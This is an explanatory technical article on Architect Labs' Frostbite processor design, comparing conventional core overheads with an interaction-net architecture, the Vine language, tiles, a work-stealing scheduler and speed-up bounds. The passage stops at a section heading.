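# The design of the Frostbite processor and the sources of its efficiency and area advantages

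## What Frostbite is and what a conventional core does

Frostbite is a design for a general-purpose processor, a chip that can run any ordinary program. Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, California, announced it on 18 November 2026 in a research post, *Introducing Frostbite*. By the company's own figures, Frostbite delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt and 8.77 times the performance per area of a small conventional core. The company's AI agents designed every level, from the compiler, which translates programs into a form the chip can run, to the circuit layout. The chip runs a program as an interaction net, a graph of nodes that a grid of small processing units, called tiles, rewrites pair by pair.

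Performance per watt is work done per second divided by power drawn. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals work done per joule, and a factor of 4.59 means Frostbite would finish the same job on about 22 percent of the energy. Performance per area is work done per second divided by chip area, which matters because area largely sets the cost of making a chip. The first ratio appears in the company's post, and the second in a press article, *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to the company. Both ratios are pre-silicon, since nobody has yet made a Frostbite chip and the power figures come from models.

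Architect Labs had launched five months earlier with $24 million from investors led by Kindred Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026). Its founders are Ebrahim Hussain, who had worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, and Aaditya Subedi, who was an AI researcher at Harvard working on code verification, according to MBT Magazine's *New Firm Emerges from Stealth; Using AI to Democratize Custom Chip Design*. They plan to sell AI software for chip design to chipmakers and to companies that do not usually develop chips, so Frostbite is also a demonstration of the product. The advantage claimed for an earlier demonstration, an AI accelerator named Redwood, was also modelled. R&D World reported that the company projected 1.75 times the throughput of a small NVIDIA module at about 47 percent less power, based on a prototype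 running at 250 MHz on a reconfigurable chip.

### The layers of a chip design

An instruction set is the list of commands a processor accepts and the bit pattern that encodes each one. Frostbite's is new, so existing software compiled for x86 or Arm chips will not run on it, and programmers have to write in Vine, a language resembling Rust, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). The microarchitecture is the arrangement of circuits that carries out the commands, and two chips with the same instruction set can have completely different microarchitectures.

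Engineers describe the microarchitecture in RTL (register-transfer level) code, which specifies in a language such as Verilog what the circuits compute and how data moves between them. Synthesis software then turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, using the kinds available in a particular manufacturing process. Layout places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them, producing a GDS file, the drawing from which a factory makes the chip. Engineers check for errors throughout this process, which is called verification.

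Estimates become more trustworthy as a design moves from synthesis to layout, because the real wire lengths are known only in layout. Faisal reports a clock speed for Frostbite of 800 MHz at synthesis, on a 7-nanometre process, and 500 MHz in the final layout.

### One instruction through a core

A conventional core works through a list of instructions. Consider one that loads a number from memory: take the address in register 5, add 8 to it, read the number stored at the resulting address and put that number in register 6. (A register is one of a few dozen storage slots inside the core.)

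The core first fetches the instruction from memory. It then decodes the instruction, using a block of logic to turn the bit pattern into signals that select the registers and the operation. It next reads the address from register 5. In the execute step, an adder adds 8 to that address, which is the only arithmetic involved. In the memory step, the core sends out the new address and waits for the number to come back, and in the write-back step it stores the number in register 6. An instruction that adds two registers skips the memory step but otherwise follows the same sequence.

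Real cores overlap these steps in a pipeline, fetching one instruction while decoding the one before. CVA6, an open-source core examined in *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2025), has six pipeline stages, but they differ slightly from the six steps above because it uses two stages to fetch and accesses memory within the execute stage. Overlapping creates extra work because programs contain many branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the core has not computed yet. A branch predictor guesses which way each branch will go, and the core discards whatever it fetched after a wrong guess.

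### Where the energy and the area go

According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, if the arithmetic alone uses one unit of energy, a register read uses about two, a read from random-access memory about ten, and a whole processor instruction about a hundred.

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) did a more careful accounting in *Understanding sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips*. They ran a high-definition video encoder on a chip with four general-purpose processors, which used 500 times as much energy as an ASIC, a chip whose circuits do only that job. According to the slides from their talk, the gap would shrink by only a factor of 20 if everything except the functional units, the circuits that do the adding and multiplying, used no energy. The functional units therefore accounted for about 5 percent of the general-purpose chip's energy.

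The remaining factor of 25 comes largely from the functional units, which are much bigger than arithmetic on 8-bit pixels requires. They used around 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while the operation itself needs less than one. This excess also explains why the 5 percent is consistent with the rougher Pennsylvania figure of 1 percent, which counts only the arithmetic.

Spreading the encoder over more cores made it faster but did not change the energy per video frame. Parallel hardware therefore does not by itself explain an energy saving, and the question for Frostbite is how much overhead each step of the computation carries. Hameed and colleagues also tried improvements that suit many kinds of program, such as instructions that operate on a whole row of numbers at once. These cut energy sevenfold, but over 90 percent of what remained was still overhead. The team got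 within a factor of three of the ASIC only by combining storage and arithmetic in large units specific to video encoding, which a general-purpose processor cannot do.

These numbers allow a ratio like 4.59. If functional units have a 5 percent share and the arithmetic is unchanged, the ratio can be at most 20, but reaching 4.59 would still require removing about 82 percent of everything else. The breakdown also comes from a 90-nanometre chip encoding video, and the reports do not give one for the reference core, the unnamed core against which Architect Labs measured Frostbite.

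Area follows a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues laid out their three cores in the same 22-nanometre process with the same tools, and measured area in gate equivalents, each the area of a simple logic gate. In CVA6, the circuits that fetch instructions took up 50,000 gate equivalents and those that decode and issue them took up 90,000, together nearly twice the 77,000 used for integer execution. The caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data and instructions, were larger still. An upgraded version of CVA6 was 16.5 percent larger than the original excluding the caches and 6 percent larger including them, which implies that the caches filled nearly two thirds of the original core.

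### In-order and out-of-order cores

That upgrade turned CVA6 from a single-issue core, which can start at most one instruction per clock cycle, into a dual-issue core, which can start two. Both versions are in-order cores, which start instructions in program order and stall when the next one is not ready. Suppose the load described above has to wait for memory, the next instruction adds the loaded number to a running total, and the one after it multiplies two unrelated numbers. An in-order core delays both the addition and the multiplication. An out-of-order core has circuits that detect that the multiplication's inputs are ready, and it runs the multiplication during the wait.

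Those circuits are substantial. Register renaming gives each result its own physical slot, so two instructions that reuse the same register do not collide. Queues hold instructions until their inputs arrive. A reorder buffer tracks all instructions in flight, so that their results still take effect in program order. Alibaba's C910, the third core that Fu and colleagues tested, has all of these.

| Core | Instructions decoded per cycle | Order | Reorder buffer entries | Average instructions completed per cycle | Area (CVA6 = 1) |
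|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | 1 | In-order | 8 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| CVA6S+ (upgraded CVA6) | 2 | In-order | 8 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| C910 | 3 | Out-of-order | 64 | 1.61 | 1.75 |

Dual issue increased work per cycle by about a third while adding very little area, and CVA6S+ had the best performance per area of the three cores. In designs targeting clock speeds above 500 MHz, the C910 did more work per joule than either in-order core, contrary to engineers' long-held assumption that out-of-order cores use much more energy to gain speed. This was partly because the in-order cores, with their shorter pipelines, needed faster, higher-power gates to reach those speeds. One implementation of each type is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that a dual-issue in-order core, the type Architect Labs used as its reference, is hard to beat on performance per area and easier to beat on performance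 per watt at higher clock speeds.

Sources describe the reference core in different terms, which can mislead. Architect Labs calls it a modern, "silicon-proven" superscalar CPU, meaning that the core already exists in manufactured chips. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) uses the term "in-order core", and Faisal uses "dual-issue, in-order". All of these descriptions are accurate. A superscalar core is any core that can start more than one instruction per cycle, in whatever order, and a dual-issue in-order core is at the low end of that range. TechSpot compares the reference core to the small cores that phone chips use for light background tasks, and adds that Architect Labs withholds its name for legal reasons.

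Cores at the top of the range are very different. Olympus, the core in NVIDIA's Vera server processor, is an out-of-order design that decodes ten instructions per cycle, which XPU.pub ranks as joint widest on the market. NVIDIA describes a large reorder buffer and many physical registers, which help the core find independent work while earlier instructions wait. *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* (Cozma and Lam, 2026) explains that the core also guesses the results of slow instructions so that the instructions depending on them can go ahead. Each Olympus core has its own 2 megabytes of second-level cache, and the chip's 88 cores share another 164 megabytes of cache, for almost 4 megabytes per core in total. Frostbite's two headline ratios do not compare it with any core of this class.

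### Caches and coherence

Processors have caches because main memory is slow and because reading a large memory uses more energy than reading a small one. According to the University of Pennsylvania slides, a larger memory uses more energy because it has longer wires, which take more charge to switch. Designers therefore arrange caches in levels, with a small one beside the core and larger ones further out, and the hardware copies data inward as the program uses it.

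When a processor has several cores, two of them may each hold a copy of the same variable, and if one changes its copy, the other is left with a stale value. The hardware prevents this through a set of rules and messages called cache coherence, for instance by cancelling every other copy before a core writes. On Vera, the network that connects the cores and keeps their caches coherent carries up to 3.4 terabytes per second.

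Architect Labs attributes the need for both the dependency-finding circuits and the coherence circuits to how mainstream languages treat memory. Any piece of code may read or change any variable, so the compiled program does not show which instructions depend on which. The hardware has to work that out again while the program runs, and it has to make all the cores appear to share a single memory. On this account, a program that kept its dependencies explicit and gave every value one owner would need neither set of circuits.

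This description fits Olympus fairly well. It fits the reference core less well, because an in-order core does little searching for independent work. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the dual-issue core could track 8 instructions in flight, while the out-of-order core could in theory track 192, with up to three instructions in each of its 64 reorder buffer entries. Coherence only matters where several cores or other devices share memory, and the reports do not give the amount of coherence circuitry included in the reference core's figures. Much of Frostbite's savings over that core would then have to come from fetching, decoding, moving data in and out of registers, and caching.

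## How interaction nets run a program

Instead of executing conventional instructions, Frostbite rewrites pairs of connected nodes in an interaction net. Whether it can save on fetching, decoding and caching depends on how this rewriting works. Yves Lafont introduced this model of computation in *Interaction Nets* (1990), inspired by proof nets, which are diagrams of proofs in linear logic. A proof in linear logic has to use each assumption exactly once.

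A net consists of nodes joined by wires. Wires attach to nodes at ports, one wire per port, and a node's type fixes how many ports it has. Every node has one principal port, and any others are auxiliary ports. When a wire joins the principal ports of two nodes, they form an active pair, and only active pairs can change. An interaction replaces the pair with a small piece of net attached to the same outside wires. The types of the two nodes determine the replacement, because each pair of types has at most one rewrite rule. The computation ends when no active pairs remain, and the remaining net is the result.

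### Adding 2 and 1

Unary notation writes a number as that many repetitions of one mark. The program inet.js, which is for experimenting with interaction nets, adds unary numbers using three types of node. A `zero` node has only a principal port. An `add1` node also has an auxiliary port, which leads to the number it adds one to, so 2 is an `add1` leading to another `add1` leading to a `zero`. An `add` node's principal port connects to the first number, and its two auxiliary ports connect to the second number and the result.

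Addition needs only two rules. When `add` forms an active pair with `zero`, both nodes disappear and the wire from the second number joins the result wire, since 0 + y is y. When `add` forms an active pair with `add1`, an `add1` appears on the result side and the `add` moves one place along the first number, since (x + 1) + y is (x + y) + 1.

| Interaction | Active pair | Net afterwards |
|---|---|---|
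| Start | | add(add1(add1(zero)), add1(zero)) |
| 1 | `add` and the first `add1` | add1(add(add1(zero), add1(zero))) |
| 2 | `add` and the next `add1` | add1(add1(add(zero, add1(zero)))) |
| 3 | `add` and `zero` | add1(add1(add1(zero))) |

The result is 3, after three interactions. None of them involved the second number, so 2 + 1,000 would also take three, while 1,000 + 2 would take 1,001. Only one active pair existed at a time, because each rewrite created the next. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, is therefore three steps long, and adding hardware would not make this addition faster.

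Some parallelism appears if another node adds 1 to the result, giving (2 + 1) + 1. At first the outer `add` cannot interact, because its principal port faces an auxiliary port of the inner one. The first rewrite of the inner addition places an `add1` opposite that principal port, so the outer addition can begin on this partial answer while the inner one continues. The calculation takes seven interactions, three inner and four outer, but only five rounds if all ready interactions run at once. This overlap requires no instructions from the programmer and no circuitry to detect it.

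### Why the order of rewriting makes no difference

Two active pairs in a net cannot share a node, because each node has only one principal port, and that port connects to only one other port. Rewriting one pair therefore leaves both nodes of the other in place and still connected. It may change what their auxiliary ports connect to, but no rule depends on that. Rewriting the two pairs in either order gives the same net after two interactions.

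The argument extends to a whole program. Suppose one run finishes after 100 interactions and another starts with a different active pair, P. Only its own rewrite can remove P, so the first run must have rewritten it at some point, say in interaction 40. P was ready from the beginning, so its rewrite can swap places with interaction 39 without changing the resulting net, and it can keep moving earlier in this way until it comes first. The run still has 100 interactions and ends in the same net. Repeating this for the second interaction, then the third, eventually turns the first run into the other one. Every order that finishes therefore gives the same result in the same number of interactions.

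This property is called strong confluence. Salikhmetov (2017), in *A better model of computation for digital physics?*, points out that together with locality and linearity it lets a net operate without a global clock. Frostbite does have a clock, but its tiles do not have to agree on an order of work. Conventional multicore programs lack strong confluence. If two threads update the same variable, the outcome can depend on which does so first, so programmers use locks to make one thread wait for the other. The IVM, the software that normally runs Vine programs, uses the freedom to process active pairs in any order to divide them among workers. According to Vine's *IVM Overview*, one thread hands out the pairs, giving more to idle workers and taking some back from overloaded ones.

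The order of interactions does affect how much memory a program needs. A search that finishes one branch before starting the next stores few nodes at any time, whereas one that pursues every branch at once has to store the nodes for all of them. Both perform the same total number of interactions, but the second could run out of space on a machine with small memories.

### Copying, discarding and a universal set of nodes

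Since a port holds only one wire, a net cannot send a value directly to two places. It also cannot leave a value unused, because the value's wire must connect to something. This property is called linearity, and it means that copying and discarding values require separate nodes.

In unary notation, a duplicating node would have its principal port on the number and two auxiliary ports for the copies. When it forms an active pair with an `add1`, it puts an `add1` on each output and moves on to the rest of the number. When it reaches the `zero`, it disappears and leaves two zeros. Copying the number 2 therefore takes three interactions and turns three nodes into six. An erasing node moves along a number the same way, removing one node per interaction.

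Duplicating larger data takes substantial work. A table of 1,024 numbers stored as a balanced tree has one node for each number and 1,023 more linking them in pairs. A duplicator must interact with every node, which takes 2,047 interactions. With enough hardware, these take only 11 rounds, one for each level of the tree, but the energy used depends on the total number of interactions. A conventional program can give a second function access to the same table by passing it one address, regardless of the table's size.

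In return, each value has a single owner, so coherence circuits are unnecessary. An interaction also uses up the two nodes it rewrites, so the machine can reuse their memory immediately. To reclaim memory, many conventional languages need a garbage collector, which is software that periodically searches memory for data no longer in use.

Lafont (1997), in *Interaction Combinators*, proved that three types of node with six rules are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation. The types are a constructor, which joins two things into one, a duplicator, and an eraser. There is one rule for each pair of types, including a type paired with itself. When two constructors or two duplicators meet, they cancel out and their auxiliary wires join up. When a constructor meets a duplicator, they pass through each other and leave two copies of each. An eraser removes any node it meets and leaves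 an eraser on each of that node's auxiliary wires.

A processor could therefore work with circuits for only these six rewrites. It would be poor at arithmetic, since even a number would have to be a structure of many nodes, so practical systems add node types for ordinary arithmetic.

### Five queens

Architect Labs illustrates the parallelism with a standard puzzle, placing five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another. A C++ program tries one position at a time. The same search as an interaction net takes 3,183 interactions with a critical path of 262 steps, so on average about 12 interactions can run in parallel at each step. The company says nobody restructured the program to get this parallelism.

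The two counts limit how fast hardware can run the program. If every interaction takes one time step, a single processing unit needs 3,183 steps, and an unlimited number of units would still need 262. Four units would need at least 796 steps, a quarter of the total, and at most 992 if no unit sat idle while work was ready. Under that condition, any step that leaves a unit idle completes all the ready work and shortens the remaining critical path by one, so there can be at most 262 such steps. Four units would therefore run the search between 3.2 and 4 times as fast as one, before counting any delay from moving nodes between them.

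The amount of parallelism depends on the program, however. Five queens is a favourable case because the branches of a search do not depend on each other. The unary addition of 2 and 1 had no parallelism, even though it was also an interaction net. The counts also do not show that the net does less work than the C++ program, because the reports do not give the number of instructions the C++ version executes.

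### From Vine code to a net

Programmers would write for Frostbite in Vine, a language that compiles ordinary-looking code to interaction nets. Vine comes from another company, Tendrils Compute, a four-person startup in Cambridge, England, that announced $30 million in funding on 10 November 2026, eight days before Architect Labs presented Frostbite. Tendrils is designing its own interaction-net processor, with thousands of parallel cores and Vine as its open-source companion language, according to *Tendrils Raises $30 Million in Seed Funding Led by Benchmark* (Chaturvedi, 2026). Architect Labs cites Vine in its post and recommends Tendrils's essay "On Interaction Nets" as an introduction to the subject.

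Vine has Rust-like syntax and the usual if-else statements and loops, according to InfoQ's *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* (2025). The compiler first checks the types, then breaks compound expressions into single steps. It groups these steps into stages, which are similar to the straight stretches of code between jumps that other compilers work with. Vine's *Stacked Flow Graphs* explains that the compiler removes commands such as `break` and `return`, which leave a loop or function early, by splitting stages wherever such an exit could happen. It next works out which variables each stage uses. Finally, according to Vine's *Architecture*, it writes one net per stage in Ivy, a low-level language for describing nets.

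To add up a list of numbers, a programmer can write a loop that adds each item to a variable called `total`. In the interaction net, one wire carries the old total into an addition node and another carries the new total out to the next round of the loop, so there is no memory location called `total` whose contents change.

The repetition relies on a rule that Vine's *Ivy's Interaction System* calls Expand. A single node can stand for a whole named net, and when another node interacts with it, the net usually takes its place. The net for a loop can contain a node that stands for the loop itself, which expands to give the next round. To end the loop, the program needs a branch node, which takes the result of a test, connects one of two alternatives and attaches an eraser to the other. If the rejected alternative is still a single unexpanded node, one interaction erases it, however much code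 it stands for.

The additions in this loop form a chain, because each needs the previous total. If the loop also did something slow to each item before adding it, that work could run on many items at once, because no wire connects one item's calculation to another's. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) describes a Tendrils demonstration in which nested loops over 200-item lists had an average of 274 steps ready to run. With lists ten times longer, the same code had an average of 2,739. If one loop sat inside another, the longer lists meant a hundred times as much work, so the critical path must also have grown about tenfold. These figures are properties of the program, not measurements of a chip, and Tendrils has published no hardware benchmarks.

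Vine stores each number in a single node rather than in unary. Vine's *Extrinsics* describes node types that hold 32-bit whole numbers and 32-bit floating-point numbers, and others for adding, multiplying, comparing and so on. Adding 1 to two million therefore takes no more interactions than adding 1 to 2, whereas the unary method would need two million and one. Duplicating a number stored in a node takes one interaction. An ordinary adder or multiplier does the arithmetic outside the net, so this step uses about as much energy as it would in a conventional core.

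The compiler also handles most of the copying. Vine inserts a step that duplicates a variable's value when the program uses the variable twice, and a step that destroys the value when the program never uses it. Vine's *Fork and Drop* mentions an exception, the value that gives a program access to input and output. A program can neither duplicate nor drop this value, so there is always exactly one. Each print command has to receive it from the command before, which keeps printed lines in the right order even though the rest of the net may run in any order.

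Arrays fit the model less well. A conventional machine stores an array in adjacent memory locations, so it can find item 700 with one small calculation and one read. Vine offers two substitutes, and Vine's *Standard Types* describes their performance.

| Operation | Vine list | Vine array |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the first item | Constant | Proportional to log n |
| Reach an arbitrary item | Proportional to n | Proportional to log n |
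| Add an item at either end | Constant | Proportional to log n |

Here n is the number of items. Logarithmic growth is typical of a tree, where each level halves the number of candidates, so reaching one item among 1,024 takes about ten levels and one among a million takes about twenty. Lists are more efficient for going through every item in order, and Vine's library notes recommend them for programs that do so regularly. Operations on Vine's maps, which look up a value by a key such as a name, also take logarithmic time. Conventional programs often use hash tables for this. A hash table lookup takes roughly constant time but depends on fast access to arbitrary positions in an array.

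### What the model costs

Frostbite has its own compiler and instruction set, which may handle some of these cases differently from the IVM. But some overhead is inherent to interaction nets, and a chip can only reduce it.

Each interaction is a tiny step. When two constructors cancel out, for example, their wires join and no arithmetic takes place, but this still counts as a full interaction. A plain search for all solutions to the five-queens problem, placing one queen per row and backing up when stuck, tests 220 squares. If the company's five-queens program works this way, it spends about 14 interactions on each square. That is not necessarily excessive, because a conventional core would also need a number of instructions to compare a square with the queens already placed. But for the net to save energy, an interaction has to use about as much energy as an instruction, or less.

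A machine running an interaction net also uses energy to read and write pointers. A pointer is a number that gives the location of something in memory, and the machine has to store the net's wires as pointers or something equivalent. When a constructor meets a duplicator, for example, the machine removes two nodes, creates four, attaches the four outside wires to them and adds four new wires between them. By comparison, an addition on a conventional core reads two registers and writes one. Since memory reads use far more energy than register reads or arithmetic, a machine that kept its nodes in a large memory would use most of its energy reading and writing pointers.

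The locations are also scattered, because neighbouring nodes in a net need not be neighbours in memory. *inet processor*, an essay on hardware for interaction nets, notes that conventional computers read sequential data much faster than data in random places. A cache usually fetches a block of adjacent data at a time, which is wasteful if the program needs only one item from it. Running nets on an ordinary processor therefore adds the bookkeeping of the net to the processor's own overhead. Dedicated hardware can avoid some of this by keeping nodes in small memories next to the circuits that rewrite them, provided the net fits.

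Changing data in place is awkward as well. A conventional core overwrites an array item with a single store. In a tree of 1,024 items, the net has to descend about ten levels and rebuild the nodes along that path around the new value. Linearity helps a little, because nothing else can be using the old version and the net doesn't have to preserve it. But the update still takes many interactions, and programs that sort numbers or transform signals make such updates constantly.

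A designer could give the chip a true array, held outside the net in ordinary memory, as Ivy holds numbers. The array would then be one value with one owner. Unless the designer relaxed the single-owner rule, operations on the array, including reads, would have to happen one after another, each passing the array to the next. Any number of cores on a conventional multicore chip can read the same table at once, but cores running a strictly linear net have to take turns or copy it.

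## The parts of the Frostbite chip

Frostbite stores the nodes of a net in small memories spread across the chip, each next to the circuits that rewrite those nodes. The smallest complete unit is the tile. According to ITBear's *AI自研CPU架构Frostbite 模拟能效达4.59倍* (2026), all tiles are identical, each has its own small memory, and a network on the chip connects them. Four tiles and four additional memories form a quad, the unit that Architect Labs compared with the reference core. The full design has 16 tiles.

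The tile counts, areas and clock speeds in the press all come from the company, so agreement between outlets does not independently confirm them. The reports do not give memory sizes, network speed, the number of clock cycles per interaction, the individual instructions or how the chip connects to main memory. The rules of interaction nets partly fill some of these gaps, because any machine that runs a net has to do certain jobs.

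### One interaction through a tile

A tile needs memory for nodes and for a list of the active pairs among them. Each node's record must contain its type and the locations its auxiliary ports lead to. To carry out an interaction, the tile takes a pair from the list, reads both nodes' records and uses their types to select the rewrite rule. It then finds free space for any new nodes, writes their records and redirects the outside wires to them. It also frees the space that held the old pair. If a new connection joins two principal ports, the tile adds that pair of nodes to the list. The tile also needs an ordinary arithmetic unit to compute with numbers.

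Much of this resembles how a conventional core reads, selects and writes back when it processes an instruction. But every pair on the list is ready, so the tile does not have to compare it with other pairs before starting. Any run that finishes must also rewrite all of those pairs eventually. A tile could therefore start one pair before finishing the last, as a pipelined core does with instructions, without needing a branch predictor or discarding work after a wrong guess.

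Two pairs cannot share a node, but a wire may connect an auxiliary port of one to an auxiliary port of the other. If two tiles rewrite those pairs at the same moment, they can conflict, because each tile must attach its end of the wire to a new node and needs the location of the node that the other is creating. The hardware has to resolve this conflict, for example by letting only one tile at a time change a given wire. Architect Labs points out that programmers do not need locks, but the chip probably contains something like a lock for individual wires.

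The tile also needs a policy for choosing the next pair, because the order affects how many nodes it has to store at once. Taking the newest pair first usually needs less memory than taking the oldest first. The reports do not give Frostbite's policy.

### The instruction set

An instruction for a conventional core names an operation and the registers that hold its inputs. In a net, the types of the two nodes determine the operation and the wires lead to the inputs, so the data structure contains most of the information an instruction would give. Frostbite still has instructions, and fetching, decoding and issuing them accounts for 6 percent of the chip's energy, according to the breakdown ITBear reports.

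The tile probably uses instructions when it applies the rule that expands a single node into a whole named net. It needs a description of that net so it can build the listed nodes and wire them together. A compiler could store each description as a short sequence of instructions, such as "create a constructor" or "join these two ports". The tile would then read instructions whenever it expanded a net, for example at the start of each round of a loop, and would run on node types alone between expansions. This is an inference from how Vine's nets work, and Frostbite's instruction set could be organised differently. ITBear reports that the company plans to publish the instruction set along with the RTL code.

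Moving a program to a new instruction set often requires little more than recompiling it. The same C source code can usually be compiled for both x86 and Arm, because C compilers exist for both. Frostbite needs programs written in Vine, so running a C program on it would require rewriting the program. The rewrite could be extensive if the program relies on several parts of the code changing the same data, since Vine's nets give each value one owner.

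Operating systems and the libraries that programs call would need the same treatment. According to ITBear, Architect Labs plans to offer an early version of an operating system and an online service that would let outsiders run Frostbite programs on an FPGA. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so it can imitate Frostbite's logic. Users could check whether programs run correctly and how many clock cycles they take, but they could learn little about a finished Frostbite chip's power use or area from those of the FPGA.

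### Local memory and L3 nodes

Architect Labs argues that data can stay in small memories next to where the chip uses it, because every value has one owner and every step is local. This would eliminate much of the area and power that conventional chips use for caching.

A cache holds copies of data from main memory, so it has to store a tag with each block that records the block's main memory address. On every access, it compares tags to check whether it holds the requested item. If a tile's memory holds the only copy of a node, the node's location in that memory can serve as its address, and no tag is needed. The reports do not give enough detail to tell whether Frostbite's local memories work this way or are small caches.

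The quad also contains four L3 nodes. A "node" here is a stop on the chip's network, not a node in an interaction net. On a conventional processor, L3 is the third level of cache, usually large and shared by several cores. Faisal calls Frostbite's L3 nodes cache nodes. The label "L3" suggests two smaller levels before them, although the reports describe only one local memory per tile. The L3 nodes presumably hold the parts of a net that do not fit in the tiles. Frostbite therefore still has a memory hierarchy, and the company claims only to have removed much of the overhead.

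Single ownership should make this hierarchy simpler to run. If the local memories are caches, a tile might hold a newer version of a node than the L3 node does, and would have to write it back before reusing the space. That write-back involves one tile and one L3 node, with no messages to the other tiles.

Nets take up more room than arrays, which offsets some of the benefit. The table of 1,024 numbers, stored as a balanced tree, needs 1,023 linking nodes with two connections each. If a connection takes 8 bytes and a number can be stored in place of the connection that would lead to it, the tree occupies about 16 kilobytes, while an ordinary array of the same 32-bit numbers occupies 4. Frostbite's format may be more compact, but a tree always has to store connections that an array does not need. A local memory would therefore hold less of a program's data than a conventional cache with the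 same capacity.

### The quad, the network and the clock

Faisal puts the area of a quad at 0.792 square millimetres on a 7-nanometre process, and that of the reference core at 0.895. The quad is therefore 11.5 percent smaller, even with its four tiles and four L3 nodes. Dividing the quad's area by four gives about 0.2 square millimetres for one tile and one L3 node together. The reports do not give separate areas for the tile and the L3 node.

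Four quads placed two by two make a four-by-four grid of sixteen tiles. They would occupy about 3.2 square millimetres, 3.5 times the area of the reference core, excluding anything needed to connect the quads or reach main memory. The published comparison used a single quad, so its results do not include the overhead of running a larger grid.

Those costs depend partly on distance. If the network links each tile only to the tiles directly beside, above and below it, as is common for grids, each tile within a quad has two neighbours and is two links from the tile diagonally opposite. In the four-by-four grid, the four inner tiles have four neighbours each, the corner tiles have two and the other eight have three. A message between opposite corners crosses six links. A message between two different tiles chosen at random would cross an average of 1.33 links in a quad and 2.67, twice as many,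 in the full grid.

Ordinary programs require messages between tiles. A rewrite can connect the principal ports of nodes in different tiles, creating an active pair that neither tile can rewrite until one of the nodes, or at least its record, crosses the network. Even a rewrite within one tile may require a message to another tile if an outside wire leads there. A compiler or scheduler can reduce this traffic by keeping connected nodes together, but cannot eliminate it for a program that spreads over several tiles. A single in-order core has no such network between its parts. In ITBear's breakdown, the network and the scheduler together use 26 percent of Frostbite's energy.

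The clock speed drops from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout, which lengthens a cycle from 1.25 to 2 nanoseconds. The slowest signal path therefore needs up to 60 percent more time than the synthesis estimate allowed. The reports do not give the location of this path. It could be inside a tile, where a redesign would need to shorten the work done in one cycle, or on a link between tiles, where an extra stage could split the link in two.

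With the same area and number of cycles per program, a chip at 500 MHz has 37.5 percent less performance per area than one at 800 MHz. The slower clock affects performance per watt much less, because the energy needed to switch a circuit does not depend directly on how often it switches. However, the slower chip loses more energy to leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching, because each program takes longer.

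### Work stealing

A tile first works through its own active pairs. When it runs out, it takes unfinished work from a neighbouring tile, and if the neighbours have none to spare, it goes inactive to save energy. PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026) adds that this removes the need for a central scheduler, which should make larger grids easier to build. The scheduler in ITBear's energy breakdown would then consist of circuits distributed among the tiles.

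Each of the 16 tiles completes an interaction per cycle, so a central unit like the IVM's dispatching thread might have to hand out 16 pairs per cycle, and it would be far from some of the tiles. Under work stealing, a busy tile communicates about scheduling only when a neighbour runs out of work.

Suppose a program starts in the upper-left tile of a quad, and that tile soon has 12 active pairs on its list. The upper-right and lower-left tiles are idle, so each takes a pair. The lower-right tile is not a neighbour of the first tile, so it has to wait until one of the other two has produced more pairs than that tile is working on, and then takes one from it. In the full grid, work that starts in one corner has to pass between tiles at least six times to reach the opposite corner. The compiler could shorten this phase by distributing the program among the tiles in advance, but the reports do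 not give the starting arrangement.

Strong confluence makes these transfers safe. On a conventional multicore chip, software can also move work between cores, but only after a programmer or compiler has divided it into pieces. In a net, every active pair is already a separate piece.

Moving a single pair to another tile can take more work than rewriting it. If the pair consists of a constructor and a duplicator, the chip has to transfer two node records and redirect the far ends of up to four wires. The move is worthwhile only if the pair leads to further work that stays on the new tile. A pair near the start of a search may grow into a branch with hundreds of interactions, whereas one near the end may finish after a single step. Software schedulers that use work stealing often take the oldest waiting item because it tends to lead to the most work. The reports do not specify how much work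 Frostbite moves at a time or how it chooses which work to move.

### How much four and sixteen tiles could gain

The five-queens program has 3,183 interactions and a critical path of 262 steps. On four tiles, it needs between 796 and 992 steps if each tile completes one interaction per step and moving work takes no time. The same calculation gives bounds for any number of tiles.

With W interactions, a critical path of length D and p tiles, the minimum is W/p or D, whichever is larger.

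Each step with an idle tile shortens the remaining critical path by one, so there can be at most D such steps. The total number of steps is largest when there are exactly D of these and each completes only one interaction. The remaining W − D interactions then run in steps that keep all p tiles busy, so the total is at most D + (W − D)/p.

For sixteen tiles, W/p is only 199, so the critical path sets the minimum at 262. The maximum is 262 + 2,921/16, which rounds down to 444.

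| Tiles | Fewest steps | Most steps | Speed-up over one tile | Share of tile time spent idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,183 | 3,183 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 796 | 992 | 3.2 to 4.0 | 0% to 20% |
| 16 | 262 | 444 | 7.2 to 12.1 | 24% to 55% |

The last column compares the 3,183 interactions with the number that the tiles could have completed in the same time. Sixteen tiles could complete 4,192 interactions in 262 steps, so even the best schedule leaves capacity for 1,009 interactions unused. In principle, thirteen tiles are enough to reach the minimum of 262 steps, and more tiles cannot lower it. Going from four tiles to sixteen would make this program between 1.8 and 3.8 times as fast, with four times the area.

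Real tiles could exceed the maximum because transfers take time and because a tile that can take work only from its neighbours may stay idle while a more distant tile has plenty. Both effects are likely to be greater in the full grid than in the quad. The minimum still holds as long as no tile completes more than one interaction per step.

A step may take more than one clock cycle. At 500 MHz, a quad would finish the search in 1.6 to 2 microseconds if each tile completed one interaction per cycle, and in 8 to 10 microseconds if each interaction occupied a tile for five cycles. The speed-up over one tile would be the same in both cases, so these ratios cannot show whether Frostbite is faster than a conventional core.

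### What an idle tile still uses

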